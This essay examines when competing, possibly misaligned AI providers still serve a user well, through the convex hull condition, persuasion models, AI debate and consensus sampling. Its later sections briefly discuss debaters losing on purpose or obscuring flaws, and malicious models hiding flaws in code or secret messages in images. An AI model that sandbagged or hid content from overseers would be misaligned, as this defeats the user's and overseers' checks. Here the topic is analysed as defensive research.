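$$L=\max_{P,Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[u]-\mathbb{E}_P[u]\;:\;\mathbb{E}_P[U_i]\ge\mathbb{E}_Q[U_i]\ \text{for every } i\Big\}.$$

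Then the smallest alignment error that any non-negative weights can achieve is exactly half of this, so $2\varepsilon=L$.

One direction takes a single line. If some weights achieve error $\varepsilon$ and no provider opposes a move from $Q$ to $P$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[u]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sum_i w_iU_i\Big]+c-\varepsilon\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\sum_i w_iU_i\Big]+c-\varepsilon\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_Q[u]-2\varepsilon .$$

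For the other direction Nascimento uses a minimax theorem, which also covers infinite sets of alternatives. With finitely many actions and states, linear programming is enough. Finding the best weights means minimising $\varepsilon$ subject to

$$-\varepsilon\;\le\;\sum_i w_iU_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\;\le\;\varepsilon\quad\text{for all } a,y,\qquad w_i\ge 0 .$$

Every linear programme has a dual, a second problem with the same optimal value. Here, give the upper limit at each pair $(a,y)$ a multiplier $p(a,y)\ge0$ and the lower limit a multiplier $q(a,y)\ge0$. The dual is to maximise $\sum(q-p)\,u$ subject to

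$$\sum p=\sum q=\tfrac12,\qquad \sum p\,U_i\ge\sum q\,U_i\ \text{ for every } i .$$

The totals of 1/2 come from the variables $\varepsilon$ and $c$, and the inequality for provider $i$ comes from the constraint $w_i \ge 0$. Doubling $p$ and $q$ turns them into lotteries $P$ and $Q$, and the quantity to maximise becomes half of $\mathbb{E}_Q[u]-\mathbb{E}_P[u]$, which is half of $L$.

The equality holds only if the weights can have any sum, and the equilibrium guarantees for fully rational users allow this. If the weights had to sum to 1, the two evenly biased drug makers would have an error of 1/4, even though no change that both accept can hurt the doctor.

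The equality also explains those guarantees without weights. Since no provider in equilibrium wants to switch to the aligned provider's rule, no provider opposes a move from the aligned outcome to the equilibrium. The user can lose at most $L$ from this move, and $L$ is the $2\varepsilon$ in the theorem.

### Shared bias

The condition fails for two prosecutors with no defence lawyer. Under correct verdicts, each prosecutor expects $\tfrac23\times2=\tfrac43$. If the judge convicts everyone, each expects $\tfrac43+\tfrac13=\tfrac53$. Both therefore prefer that she always convict, which lowers her expected payoff from 2 to 5/3. They can bring this about by both staying silent, which is an equilibrium.

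The prosecutors are providers whose utilities all depart from the user's in the same direction. Averaging cannot remove this bias, even with a third prosecutor, because an average of utilities that all favour conviction also favours conviction. Adding one defence lawyer is enough.

Shared bias is easy to overlook when providers are visibly at odds. The makers of drugs A and B compete for every prescription, and as long as the doctor must choose one of the two drugs their biases cancel. Now let her prescribe nothing, and suppose that this is the right choice for half of her patients, while A is right for a quarter and B for a quarter. The bias is again an even split between the right treatment and the maker's own drug. Compare two ways of treating everyone:

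| What the doctor does | Doctor | Maker of A | Maker of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribes nothing to anyone | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Gives everyone a drug that won't work, A and B equally often | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Neither company minds the change, and the doctor loses 1/2, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 1/4. It is also no more than that. The two makers' utilities add up to the doctor's plus 1/2 when she prescribes a drug, and to exactly the doctor's when she doesn't, so subtracting 1/4 from the sum leaves an error of 1/4 everywhere. (If one of the drugs always worked, so that prescribing nothing was always a mistake, the smallest error would be 1/6.)

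"No drug" is like the drug in the earlier example whose maker had no model. But a missing drug maker may later enter the market, while few companies earn money when a patient takes no drug.

With the heavier bias of one quarter to three quarters, the result is much worse. Suppose a patient needs no drug, but the doctor tosses a coin between A and B instead of prescribing nothing. Each maker loses 1/4 because the treatment is wrong and gains $\tfrac12\times\tfrac34=\tfrac38$ from the chance of a sale. Both makers gain overall and the doctor loses 1, so $\varepsilon$ is 1/2 and the guarantee is empty. The same happens whenever less than a third of each maker's utility depends on the right treatment. When the doctor had to choose between the two drugs, any share above zero was enough for an exact match.

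A model deployed by an insurer that saves money when the doctor prescribes nothing would fix this. If the insurer puts a quarter of its utility on the right treatment and three quarters on "no drug", then each of the doctor's three options is favoured by exactly one provider, so the biases cancel again and the error is zero. Patients would be better off even though the insurer is as badly aligned as the drug makers.

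Failing the test is a warning and doesn't prove that the user will do badly. The two heavily biased makers without an insurer fail it, yet the doctor makes no mistakes in equilibrium if both makers know what each patient needs, she has no information of her own, and she picks one model, as in the selection game. Any wrong prescription is for a drug that at least one of the companies doesn't sell, and that company gains if she gets it right. It can deploy a version of the model she currently uses with that mistake corrected, and she will switch to it. Both companies would like her to overprescribe, but each gains by correcting overprescription of the other's drug. The prosecutors both benefit from every wrongful conviction, so neither has a reason to correct one. A shared bias is therefore most dangerous when every provider benefits from each individual mistake.

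### States that no provider can change

The test as stated is too strict in one respect. Consider a lone provider that gets half of its utility from the right treatment and half from the patient having a severe disease, perhaps because it also sells hospital equipment. Whatever the disease is, this provider and the doctor rank the treatments identically, so the provider would willingly tell her everything. But the provider is indifferent between a mild case treated correctly and a severe case treated wrongly, since each gives it 1/2, while the doctor is worse off by 1 in the second case. The test therefore gives $\varepsilon = 1/2$, the worst possible value.

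No chatbot can make a mild disease severe, so a comparison of this kind shouldn't count. The remedy is to replace the constant $c$ with a function of the state, $c(y)$, and to compare lotteries only when each state has the same probability in all of them. The lone provider's error is then zero. Collina and colleagues state their condition with a single constant, but their proof also works with $c(y)$. The state is drawn at random before anyone speaks, so $c(y)$ has the same average in the equilibrium and after a provider switches, and it cancels as before.

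A further refinement weights each state by its actual probability, which stops rare cases from dominating the result. For the two prosecutors, the original test considers a court in which every defendant is innocent, where convicting them all lowers the judge's utility by 1. If two in three defendants are guilty, the worst change for the judge that the prosecutors would accept is to convict all the innocent and acquit a quarter of the guilty. The prosecutors still expect 4/3 each, and the judge's expected utility falls from 2 to 3/2. Her guarantee rises from 1 to 3/2, which is more precise but still less than the 5/3 she gets with no advice.

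### Not a vote among the models

Under the unanimity test, one provider with a reason to object is enough to block a harmful change, however many providers are on the other side. The condition does not require the user to follow the majority of the models or average their answers. Suppose the maker of drug A deploys four models, the maker of drug B deploys one, and each model recommends its sponsor's drug. A majority vote always picks A. The condition still holds exactly, because the weight on A's maker can be spread over its four models, and copies of a provider change neither the convex hull nor the set of changes that every provider accepts.

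The weights needn't be equal either. In one test on film ratings, Collina and colleagues found that the plain average of 100 simulated raters was further from viewers' actual ratings than the best single rater, but a weighted combination came much closer.

### Which objections to Harsanyi carry over

A long-standing difficulty for Harsanyi is comparing one person's utility with another's. If society's utility is a weighted sum, someone has to decide how much a unit of each member's utility counts, and expected utility theory supplies no common unit. The convex hull condition avoids this difficulty because it requires only that some weights exist. If a drug company's utility is multiplied by ten, dividing its weight by ten gives the same sum. Nascimento confirms that rescaling the members' utilities also leaves the approximate version unchanged. The user's own scale does matter, since $\varepsilon$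 is measured in her units.

Sen and others objected to Harsanyi's use of the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism (Mongin 1994, *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*). They argued that utilities representing choices between lotteries need not measure how well off people are, so a weighted sum of them need not measure the general welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply by starting from a utilitarian ranking of options without risk. If that ranking extends to lotteries in a way that meets the theorem's conditions, any observer who also meets them must use a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. A user of AI models can ignore this dispute because a drug company's utility matters to her only as a guide to what the company will do, and nobody claims that the weighted sum measures what is good for the world.

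The reliance on expected utility does carry over. A hospital may want to keep the share of patients harmed below some limit, or to give two groups of patients the same chance of recovery. Aims like these depend on the whole pattern of results rather than an average over single cases, so the step that adds up expected utilities no longer applies. Nascimento mentions a partial reply by McCarthy and colleagues (2020) that, under smoothness assumptions, preferences that depart from expected utility can still look like a weighted sum for small changes. This helps less here than in social choice, because a provider that goes from silence to full disclosure may change a great deal at once.

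A user may also be unable to rank some outcomes. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) represents such a person by a set of utility functions. Harsanyi's theorem is weaker in that setting. Under the rules that Danan, Gajdos and Tallon described in 2015, the planner may adopt a smaller set than the members have, even if all the members have the same one. A user with several candidate utility functions would have to run the unanimity test on each, since a market could pass for one and fail for another.

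Differing beliefs are the most serious problem. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that the theorem fails when the preferences rest on subjective probabilities. Nascimento recounts a stronger 1998 result by Mongin: if the members' tastes and beliefs vary enough, respecting unanimity forces society to copy one member's tastes and one member's beliefs. This happens because people can agree on a choice while disagreeing about its consequences.

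The heavily biased drug makers' utilities meet the condition with no error, but if the companies hold different probabilities, both can prefer a coin toss to full disclosure. Suppose again that there are two drugs and no third option, and that each company is 90 per cent sure that its rival's drug is the one that works. Each expects $\tfrac14+\tfrac34\times0.1=0.325$ from full disclosure, but $\tfrac12\times\tfrac14+\tfrac12\times\tfrac34=0.5$ if the doctor ignores the evidence and tosses a coin. With shared probabilities, they could not both prefer the coin toss, because their expected utilities add up to 5/4 under full disclosure and only 1 under the coin toss.

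Nascimento shows that an approximate version holds when the members' tastes are nearly the same, since society can then average their beliefs with little loss. Competing drug companies' tastes differ more than that. Collina and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a common prior, which matters as much in their model as the convex hull condition. A market could satisfy the convex hull condition perfectly while its companies held quite different views about which products work.

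## The claim that opposed interests are enough

The belief that advisers keep each other honest by disagreeing is much older than the convex hull condition. Gentzkow and Kamenica, in *Competition in persuasion*, trace it through media ownership rules, First Amendment law and adversarial trials. If it is right, a user doesn't need some weighted average of her providers' utilities to match her own, only providers whose interests conflict. Economists have examined this belief in several models and found that whether it holds depends on what stops an adviser from lying and how the advisers' interests differ.

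### Advisers who can hide facts but not forge them

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), assume that the user can verify any fact an adviser shows her, so an adviser can keep quiet but cannot lie. A single adviser may then be enough if the user is shrewd. For example, a doctor may know that a drug's maker has trial results and wants sales. A maker with excellent results publishes them. The doctor then takes silence as a sign that the results are less than excellent, so a maker with good results publishes too, and so on down to the worst.

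Competition matters more when the doctor takes evidence at face value and doesn't ask what is missing. Milgrom and Roberts show that she can still reach the decision she would make with all the facts if, for every other decision, some informed party would prefer the full-information one. That party can then produce the missing facts. This condition can be met if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. The second case is close to the convex hull condition, since a decision that maximises a weighted sum of the parties' utilities cannot be changed without hurting one of them.

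### Advisers whose words are cheap

A doctor can check a citation or a calculation in a chatbot's answer, but often not its overall judgement. If the chatbot also hasn't committed to a conversation rule, its messages are cheap talk. *A Model of Expertise* (Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, 2001) studies two experts whose messages are cheap talk, in a problem with one dimension, such as the dose of a drug. Both experts know the ideal dose, and each wants a dose that differs from it by a fixed amount. The second expert hears the first before speaking.

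If both experts want a higher dose, the doctor does no better by consulting both than the less biased one alone. If one wants a higher dose and the other a lower one, she generally gains from hearing both, but she still doesn't learn the ideal dose in every case. She can do so if the experts have a further round for rebuttal.

Marco Battaglini, in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002), finds that advice can be much better when a decision has several dimensions. Suppose the doctor chooses a dose $d$ and a length of hospital stay $s$, and two advisers know the ideal values $d^*$ and $s^*$. A drug company wants the dose to be $m$ above the ideal, and a hospital company wants the stay to be $n$ days too long. Their losses are

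$$(d-d^*-m)^2+(s-s^*)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad(d-d^*)^2+(s-s^*-n)^2 .$$

The doctor asks the drug company only about the stay and the hospital company only about the dose. If the hospital company reports the dose truthfully, the drug company loses $m^2$ whatever it says, plus more if it misreports the stay. So it tells the truth, and the hospital company does too, by the same reasoning. This holds however large the biases $m$ and $n$ are.

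With suitably chosen questions, the method also works for biases in any two directions that are not parallel. Directly opposed biases are parallel, so the method does not cover them. If an insurer that wants a lower dose replaces the hospital company, both advisers will be truthful about the stay, but neither will be disinterested about the dose. Battaglini's doctor benefits because her advisers' conflicts with her are about different things, not because the advisers are opposed to each other.

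Both results are also weaker than the convex hull theorems because they show only that a good equilibrium exists. Cheap talk always has a bad equilibrium too, in which the advisers' messages carry no information and the user ignores them.

### Committed advisers and the evidence they can produce

Commitment brings the problem closer to deployed AI models. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) compare what competing senders reveal with what they would reveal if they colluded by choosing their rules jointly. The effect of competition is ambiguous in general, but they identify a condition on the available evidence under which competition never reveals less than collusion, whatever the senders want. Roughly, each sender must be able to move from any situation to any more informative one on its own.

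That condition holds in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017), where a sender can correlate its evidence with everyone else's in any way. Each sender can add information but can't remove what the others have supplied. So if any sender would prefer a more informative outcome, the current one can't be an equilibrium in which senders don't randomise over rules.

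However, the comparison with collusion gives the user only a weak guarantee. Two prosecutors who collude will say nothing to a judge who already leans towards conviction, so competition meets the guarantee even if competing prosecutors also say nothing.

When senders have few kinds of evidence to choose from, even directly opposed senders can leave the receiver poorly informed. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, give an example with two equally likely states. One sender wins if the receiver's belief ends at exactly 25 or 75 per cent, and the other wins if it ends at exactly 26 or 74 per cent. Each has a test that produces its own winning beliefs, and each can also run a tiny test that moves a belief of 50 per cent by little more than one point. Either sender can use the tiny test to spoil the other's result, by shifting a belief from 75 to 74 per cent or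 from 74 to 75. In the only equilibrium both senders run the tiny test, and the receiver's belief stays between about 47 and 53 per cent. Either sender alone would have told her far more. The payoffs are contrived, but the example shows that opposed interests are not enough unless the advisers are able to be informative.

### A prosecutor who only wants convictions

The lawyers in the earlier courtroom example cared whether the defendant was guilty, and their utilities added up to the judge's. Now suppose they care only about the verdict. The judge's payoffs, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

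| Verdict | Defendant is | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence lawyer | Both lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convict | guilty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Convict | innocent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Acquit | guilty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Acquit | innocent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The lawyers' interests are directly opposed, with utilities that always add up to 1, and the convex hull condition fails as badly as it can. Any weighted sum of their utilities gives a conviction the same value whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, while the judge values it at 1 if the defendant is guilty and 0 if innocent. The closest a weighted sum can get is to value a conviction at 1/2 in both cases, so $\varepsilon=1/2$ and the guarantee $V^*-2\varepsilon$ is $1-1=0$. Weighting the states by their actual probabilities raises the guarantee only to 1/3, although the judge is right two times in three without any advice.

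But in the selection game, where the judge relies on whichever lawyer's rule works best for her, she gets every verdict right in equilibrium. Suppose eight of twelve defendants are guilty, and the rule she currently uses leads her to convict one innocent defendant and acquit one who is guilty.

| Rule | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | All convictions | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
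| Current rule | 7 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Full disclosure | 8 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Prosecutor's correction | 8 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Defence lawyer's correction | 7 | 0 | 7 | 11 |

Neither lawyer gains by switching to full disclosure, because it produces the same eight convictions. But the prosecutor can offer the current rule with the wrongful acquittal corrected. The judge prefers that rule and chooses it, so the prosecutor gets a ninth conviction. The defence lawyer can likewise gain an acquittal by correcting the wrongful conviction. The same reasoning applies to any rule short of full disclosure. The prosecutor gains by correcting any wrongful acquittal, and the defence lawyer gains by correcting any wrongful conviction.

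The convex hull condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. In their proof, Collina and colleagues consider only one deviation, a switch to the rule an aligned provider would deploy. In the table, this means comparing the first two rows. Each lawyer ranks those rows equally, so no weighting of the two equalities can yield a contradiction. The corrections that rule out the bad outcome are in the other two rows.

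In the example of the two drug makers, the alignment condition holds exactly as long as some share of each company's utility, however small, depends on the patient getting the right drug. When that share reaches zero, $\varepsilon$ jumps from 0 to 1/2. The doctor's outcome does not change, because each company still gains by correcting every prescription that wrongly favours its rival.

### A judge who listens to both sides

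A lawyer in the selection game can copy the rival's rule and correct its mistakes. This is harder if the judge hears both lawyers and each must gather evidence independently, because neither can then target the cases the other gets wrong. Ravindran and Cui study this harder problem, with senders who choose tests at the same time and test results that are independent given the state. The receiver sees both the chosen tests and their results. The senders' payoffs depend on her resulting beliefs and always add up to a constant. Everyone knows what everyone else wants, an assumption that *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) relaxes by making each expert's bias uncertain.

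Their argument is easy to follow in the courtroom with two-thirds of defendants guilty:

1. The prosecutor can secure a conviction rate of 2/3 by disclosing everything, whatever the defence does. The defence lawyer can secure an acquittal rate of 1/3 in the same way. These rates add up to 1, so in any equilibrium each lawyer gets exactly that much.

2. Suppose the defence leaves some doubt. Say it reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, which leaves the judge at a belief of 1/2.

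3. The prosecutor can respond with a test that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and nine in ten innocent ones. When the two reports conflict in this way, the probability of guilt is $1/1.9$, or about 53 per cent, and the judge convicts. She now convicts 29 defendants in 30, so the prosecutor gets more than 2/3, which step 1 rules out.

If the defence leaves less doubt than this, the prosecutor needs a stronger report. He can always make one by applying "guilty" to fewer innocent defendants, and he still convicts all the guilty ones and some innocent ones. The defence can exploit any doubt the prosecutor leaves in the same way, so both disclose everything in every equilibrium. Ambiguity could help a lawyer who was the only adviser, but here an opponent can use it to sway the decision the other way.

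With more than two states, Ravindran and Cui require the senders' utilities to be "globally nonlinear". For any two states, a sender's expected payoff can be plotted as the receiver's belief moves from certainty of one to certainty of the other. If the graph is a straight line, evidence that separates the two states doesn't change that sender's payoff on average. The receiver learns the state in every equilibrium if and only if, for every pair of states, at least one sender's graph is not a straight line.

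In one example of the exception, a politician faces a low, medium or high climate threat and can pass no law, a weak law or a strong one. An oil lobby's payoffs from these choices are 1, 1/2 and 0, and an environmental lobby's are 0, 1/2 and 1. If the politician would pass the strong law for both a medium and a high threat, the lobbies may leave her unsure which of the two she faces, but she always learns whether the threat is low.

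Collina and colleagues regard global nonlinearity as a serious restriction because, in a standard model, it requires a different best action in every state, so it fails whenever there are more states than actions. But such a failure can be harmless, since the politician loses nothing by confusing two states that call for the same law. Ravindran and Cui show that a receiver with finitely many actions always learns enough to take her best action, provided that no one is indifferent between two actions in any state.

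That last proviso restricts the result. Suppose one company makes drugs A1 and A2, its rival makes B1 and B2, and each cares only about whether the doctor prescribes one of its own, so their interests are directly opposed. If a patient needs A1 with probability 0.6 and A2 with probability 0.4, the first company makes the sale in both cases. Silence from both companies is then an equilibrium, in which the doctor prescribes A1 to everyone and is wrong 40% of the time. Opposed advisers disclose information that affects who makes the sale, but may withhold other information the doctor needs. If both companies put any weight on recovery, the convex hull condition holds exactly, and a doctor who picks one model gets the right drug.

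### How far the result stretches

Real providers' interests are rarely completely opposed. For instance, all of them may benefit a little when patients recover. Ravindran and Cui show that if payoffs are close to constant-sum and the nonlinearity condition holds in the limit, every equilibrium is close to full revelation. Full revelation also follows if some subset of the senders has payoffs that cancel and meets the condition, whatever the other senders want.

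Ravindran and Cui conclude that a decision-maker adding one expert to a panel should choose the one who disagrees with the panel most. This may not hold for partial disagreement. When the senders' interests are not constant-sum, adding a sender can create an equilibrium that is less informative than any without that sender, and Ravindran and Cui also find cases in which making two senders disagree more leaves the receiver less informed. So a user who replaces one of two like-minded models with a moderately different one is not guaranteed better advice.

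If senders choose their tests one after another, each seeing the earlier choices, some equilibria can leave the receiver uninformed even when simultaneous choice would always inform her. AI companies release models at different times and can see what their rivals have deployed, so assuming that they choose simultaneously may be too optimistic.

The assumptions about the senders' evidence are weaker. In one variant, two lobbyists can choose only how many people a scientist tests for the effects of a chemical, with full disclosure as the limiting case. Except in special cases, at least one lobbyist can still gain by ordering enough tests whenever the other leaves the politician in doubt, so in equilibrium the politician learns everything she needs.

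### What the two conditions share

Convex hull alignment and direct opposition look unrelated, since one ties the providers' interests to the user's and the other concerns only their interests relative to each other. But both ensure that someone benefits from correcting the user's mistakes. Let $a^*$ be the right action in state $y$ and $a$ a wrong one. If the convex hull condition holds exactly, then

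$$\sum_i w_i\big[U_i(a^*,y)-U_i(a,y)\big]=u(a^*,y)-u(a,y)>0 ,$$

so at least one provider must gain from the correction. If the providers' utilities add up to a constant, then

$$\sum_i\big[U_i(a^*,y)-U_i(a,y)\big]=0 ,$$

so again at least one provider gains, unless all of them are indifferent, as they were between A1 and A2. Two prosecutors meet neither condition, and neither of them gains when the judge acquits an innocent defendant.

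In the selection game, it is enough that every correction benefits some provider, because that provider can offer it, as the lawyers did. This result assumes, for simplicity, that each action is either right or wrong, that the providers know the state, and that the user has no information of her own. Milgrom and Roberts found essentially the same requirement for a user who takes evidence at face value.

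The opposed-interests condition is weaker than either of the other conditions. It is also easier to check, because checking it involves only one mistake at a time and no weights. But the argument requires more of the providers. A company must know its rival's conversation rule well enough to reproduce it with a single change, whereas the convex hull theorem requires only that the company could deploy the rule an aligned provider would use. The convex hull theorem also covers users with private information and decisions that can be partly right. In those decisions, removing one bad case from a recommendation may change how the user interprets the recommendation in the other cases, and the provider that made the correction might regret it.

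A user might therefore treat the conditions as complementary. The convex hull condition is the natural one to use when the providers share some of her aims and their biases cancel. Opposition can protect her even when the providers share none of her aims, if they oppose each other on every choice she could make. The convex hull condition implies nothing about that case.

### AI debate

The lawyers' exchange of corrections resembles a debate, and Collina and colleagues say the same of their simulations of the selection game. Each simulated provider starts with the rule that would be best for it if it were the only adviser. The providers then take turns challenging the rule the user has chosen, and a challenge succeeds only if it raises both the challenger's utility and the user's. When utilities were based on film ratings by fans of different genres, about a quarter of the groups of providers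 ended up serving the user better than her worst equilibrium would have.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two systems take turns arguing about a question, and a human judge picks the winner. Each is trained only to win, so the game is zero-sum. They hope that refuting a lie is easier than maintaining one, which would make honesty the best strategy. They support this with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge with limited time who checks a proof from one adviser can settle questions in the class NP. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that is probably much larger.

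A debater wants to be declared the winner, whereas a provider in the models above wants the user to take a particular action. These aims coincide when there are two possible verdicts and each debater's side is fixed, since a prosecutor wins exactly when the judge convicts. They differ when debaters can choose their positions. A debater that cares only about winning will argue for whichever position is easier to defend, but a drug company will keep arguing for its own drug. Collina and colleagues add that the providers in their model may share some goals, and that the user may have many actions to choose from.

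The rules of a debate create the opposition, so nobody has to find companies whose commercial biases happen to cancel. But the developer must successfully train both systems to try to win. A system with a hidden preference for one verdict might lose on purpose, and two systems with the same hidden preference would be like the two prosecutors. Debate therefore needs its own alignment assumption, though it is narrower than assuming that either system shares the user's aims.

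Debate also assumes a less capable user. The judge in the persuasion models knows each lawyer's rule and draws every correct inference from what she hears. Debate is meant for a judge who can't follow the whole argument, so a dishonest debater can win by being obscure. For example, the dishonest debater can present a long argument with a flaw somewhere inside. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step, in which case opposed interests don't help the user much.

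Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras address this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then challenges one of these estimates, and the process repeats on that smaller claim until the question is simple enough for a human to judge. An honest estimator needs only to give probabilities that the prover cannot show to be wrong, so it no longer has to locate the hidden flaw. Under this protocol an honest debater can win with computing power comparable to its opponent's, provided that the main conclusion is stable, meaning that it doesn't depend on very small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. A long proof may not be stable in this sense if a single wrong step would invalidate its conclusion.

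## The claim that one aligned provider among several is enough

Either cancelling biases or opposed interests can protect a user even when all the providers are misaligned. Other researchers still require full alignment, but only from some of the providers, and the user may not know which ones.

In the model of Collina and colleagues, one provider whose utility is exactly the user's is enough to guarantee her at least $V^*$ in every equilibrium, because the convex hull condition then holds without error, with a weight of 1 on that provider and 0 on all the others. The proof in this case uses only that provider's inequality, so the result for a user who consults every provider no longer needs the identical induced distribution condition.

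The user doesn't need to know which provider is aligned, because she observes every conversation rule and can work out how much each model would help her. Her problem is harder when nobody is sure that any provider is aligned, or when she can't judge the models this way.

### Providers that may want what the user wants

*Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, by Gradwohl, Hahn, Hoefer and Smorodinsky, studies a version of the selection game in which each sender may or may not be aligned with the receiver and the senders are unsure of one another's preferences.

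The main example has two experts advising a policymaker, but it works equally well with two providers advising a doctor. A drug helps half of her patients and harms the other half, and both providers know which. Each provider earns a commission on nine patients in ten, depending on the patient's insurance, and wants those patients to get the drug whether or not it helps them. On the remaining patients, it earns nothing and wants what the doctor wants. The commissions are independent, and neither provider can see the other's.

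A lone provider would recommend the drug for every patient the drug helps and every patient who brings the provider a commission. Out of 200 patients, the provider would recommend it for all 100 the drug helps and 90 of the 100 it harms. The drug helps just over half of the patients it is recommended for, so the doctor follows the advice and makes the right choice for 110 patients.

Now suppose there are two providers, and the doctor relies on provider 1, which uses this rule.

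1. Provider 2 can copy the effects of the rule. It can't see provider 1's commissions, but it can warn against the drug for a random tenth of the patients it harms. The doctor and provider 2 would then both do exactly as well as they do now.
2. Of the 90 harmed patients who would still get the drug, 9 bring provider 2 no commission. Provider 2 would rather they didn't get it, so it adds truthful warnings for those 9.
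3. The doctor would now be right about 119 patients, so she switches to provider 2, which is also better off.

A move of this kind succeeds against any rule under which the doctor makes mistakes, so she makes none in any equilibrium. The lawyers in the earlier example corrected each other's mistakes because their interests were opposed, but these two providers have the same bias and correct each other only because they earn nothing on some patients.

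| Providers, and how the doctor uses them | Commission on 9 in 10 patients | Commission on every patient |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 55% right | 50% right |
| Two providers, and she relies on one | 100% right | as low as 50% right |
| Two providers, and she hears both | as low as 59.5% right | as low as 50% right |

The last row shows that hearing more advice can hurt her. If she hears both providers, each can keep the rule it would use alone. Neither gains by changing its rule, because it can't overturn the other's honest warning. Under these rules, she avoids harming a patient only if at least one provider earns no commission on that patient. Gradwohl and colleagues conclude that the receiver should restrict herself to one sender even when she could consult them all.

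The paper's general theorem requires less than the word "aligned" suggests. Whatever the right action is, and whatever one provider's interests are, every other provider must have some chance of wanting that action. A provider needs to agree with the user only in the case at hand, and the agreement can be a coincidence. In another of the paper's examples, a regulator deciding whether to restrict e-cigarettes cares about smoking among young people. One lobbyist cares only about lung cancer, and the other only about whether women smoke more than men. The regulator still learns what she needs because each lobbyist sometimes happens to want what she wants.

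The timing matters, however, because the providers commit to their rules before they know which patients will bring a commission. That assumption is reasonable if a company's interests vary from case to case, but not if the company is permanently aligned or misaligned and knows which. Suppose each company has a 1/10 probability of being aligned and knows whether it is when it deploys its model. Any misaligned company can then recommend the drug for everyone. If its rival is also misaligned, both already get what they want, and if its rival is aligned, the doctor will use the rival's model anyway. The chance that at least one company is aligned is 19 per cent, and the doctor is right 59.5 per cent of the time on average.

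The theorem also depends on providers pursuing very small gains. Under the theorem, the doctor is always right even if only one patient in a million brings no commission. But then a provider that leaves the lone-provider rule in place gives up at most about a millionth of its utility. If providers ignore gains that small, she may be right little more than half the time.

### Why a chance of alignment doesn't satisfy the convex hull condition

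When both providers earn a commission on the same patient, both want the drug prescribed whether or not it helps. No weighted sum of their utilities can match the doctor's utility for that patient, so $\varepsilon$ is 1/2 and the convex hull guarantee is vacuous. The doctor still makes no mistakes in the selection game.

Conversely, the two heavily biased drug makers satisfy the convex hull condition exactly, but they fail the condition that Gradwohl and colleagues need, because the maker of A never wants the doctor to prescribe B. Neither assumption therefore implies the other, though Collina and colleagues call theirs arguably more general because it doesn't require uncertainty about the providers' utilities or any chance that one of the providers is aligned.

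If each provider is permanently either aligned or misaligned, the convex hull condition holds with no error whenever at least one is aligned. If $k$ providers are each independently aligned with probability $q$, the chance that at least one is aligned is $1-(1-q)^k$. For ten providers with a 10 per cent chance each, this is about 65 per cent. It would be much lower if the same causes tended to misalign all of them.

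### Sampling when some of the models are safe

All of these results rely on providers responding to incentives. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) drops this assumption and treats each model as a fixed probability distribution over outputs. It assumes that some $s$ of the $k$ models are safe, meaning that they rarely produce an unsafe output. The user doesn't know which models are safe, and the others may be malicious. She may also be unable to recognise an unsafe output, because a model can hide a flaw in a long program, or a secret message in an image, in ways that no inspection can reliably detect.

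Their algorithm makes up to $n$ attempts to produce an answer. Each attempt has three steps:

1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and let it write an answer.
2. Look up the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to that exact answer.
3. Accept the answer with probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these numbers divided by the average of all $k$.

If all $n$ attempts fail, the algorithm abstains and returns nothing.

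The chance that an attempt writes a particular answer is the average of all $k$ probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the $s$ lowest. This can't be more than the average over the $s$ safe models, whichever they are, so the total risk satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{unsafe answer}]\;\le\; n\times\text{average risk of the } s \text{ safest models}.$$

Suppose a user asks three models for a short program. Two are safe, and the third always writes a program with a hidden flaw.

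| Program | Safe model 1 | Safe model 2 | Malicious model | Average of the two lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sound program | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.195 |
| Second sound program | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Flawed program | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 |

If she picked a model at random, she would get the flawed program 34 per cent of the time. With the algorithm, each attempt returns an answer with probability $0.195+0.200+0.010=0.405$. Over five attempts, she gets the flawed program 2.3 per cent of the time, which is within the bound of 5 per cent, and no answer 7.5 per cent of the time ($0.595^5$). The malicious model can't promote its own program, but it makes the algorithm reject the sound programs more often by giving them a probability of zero.

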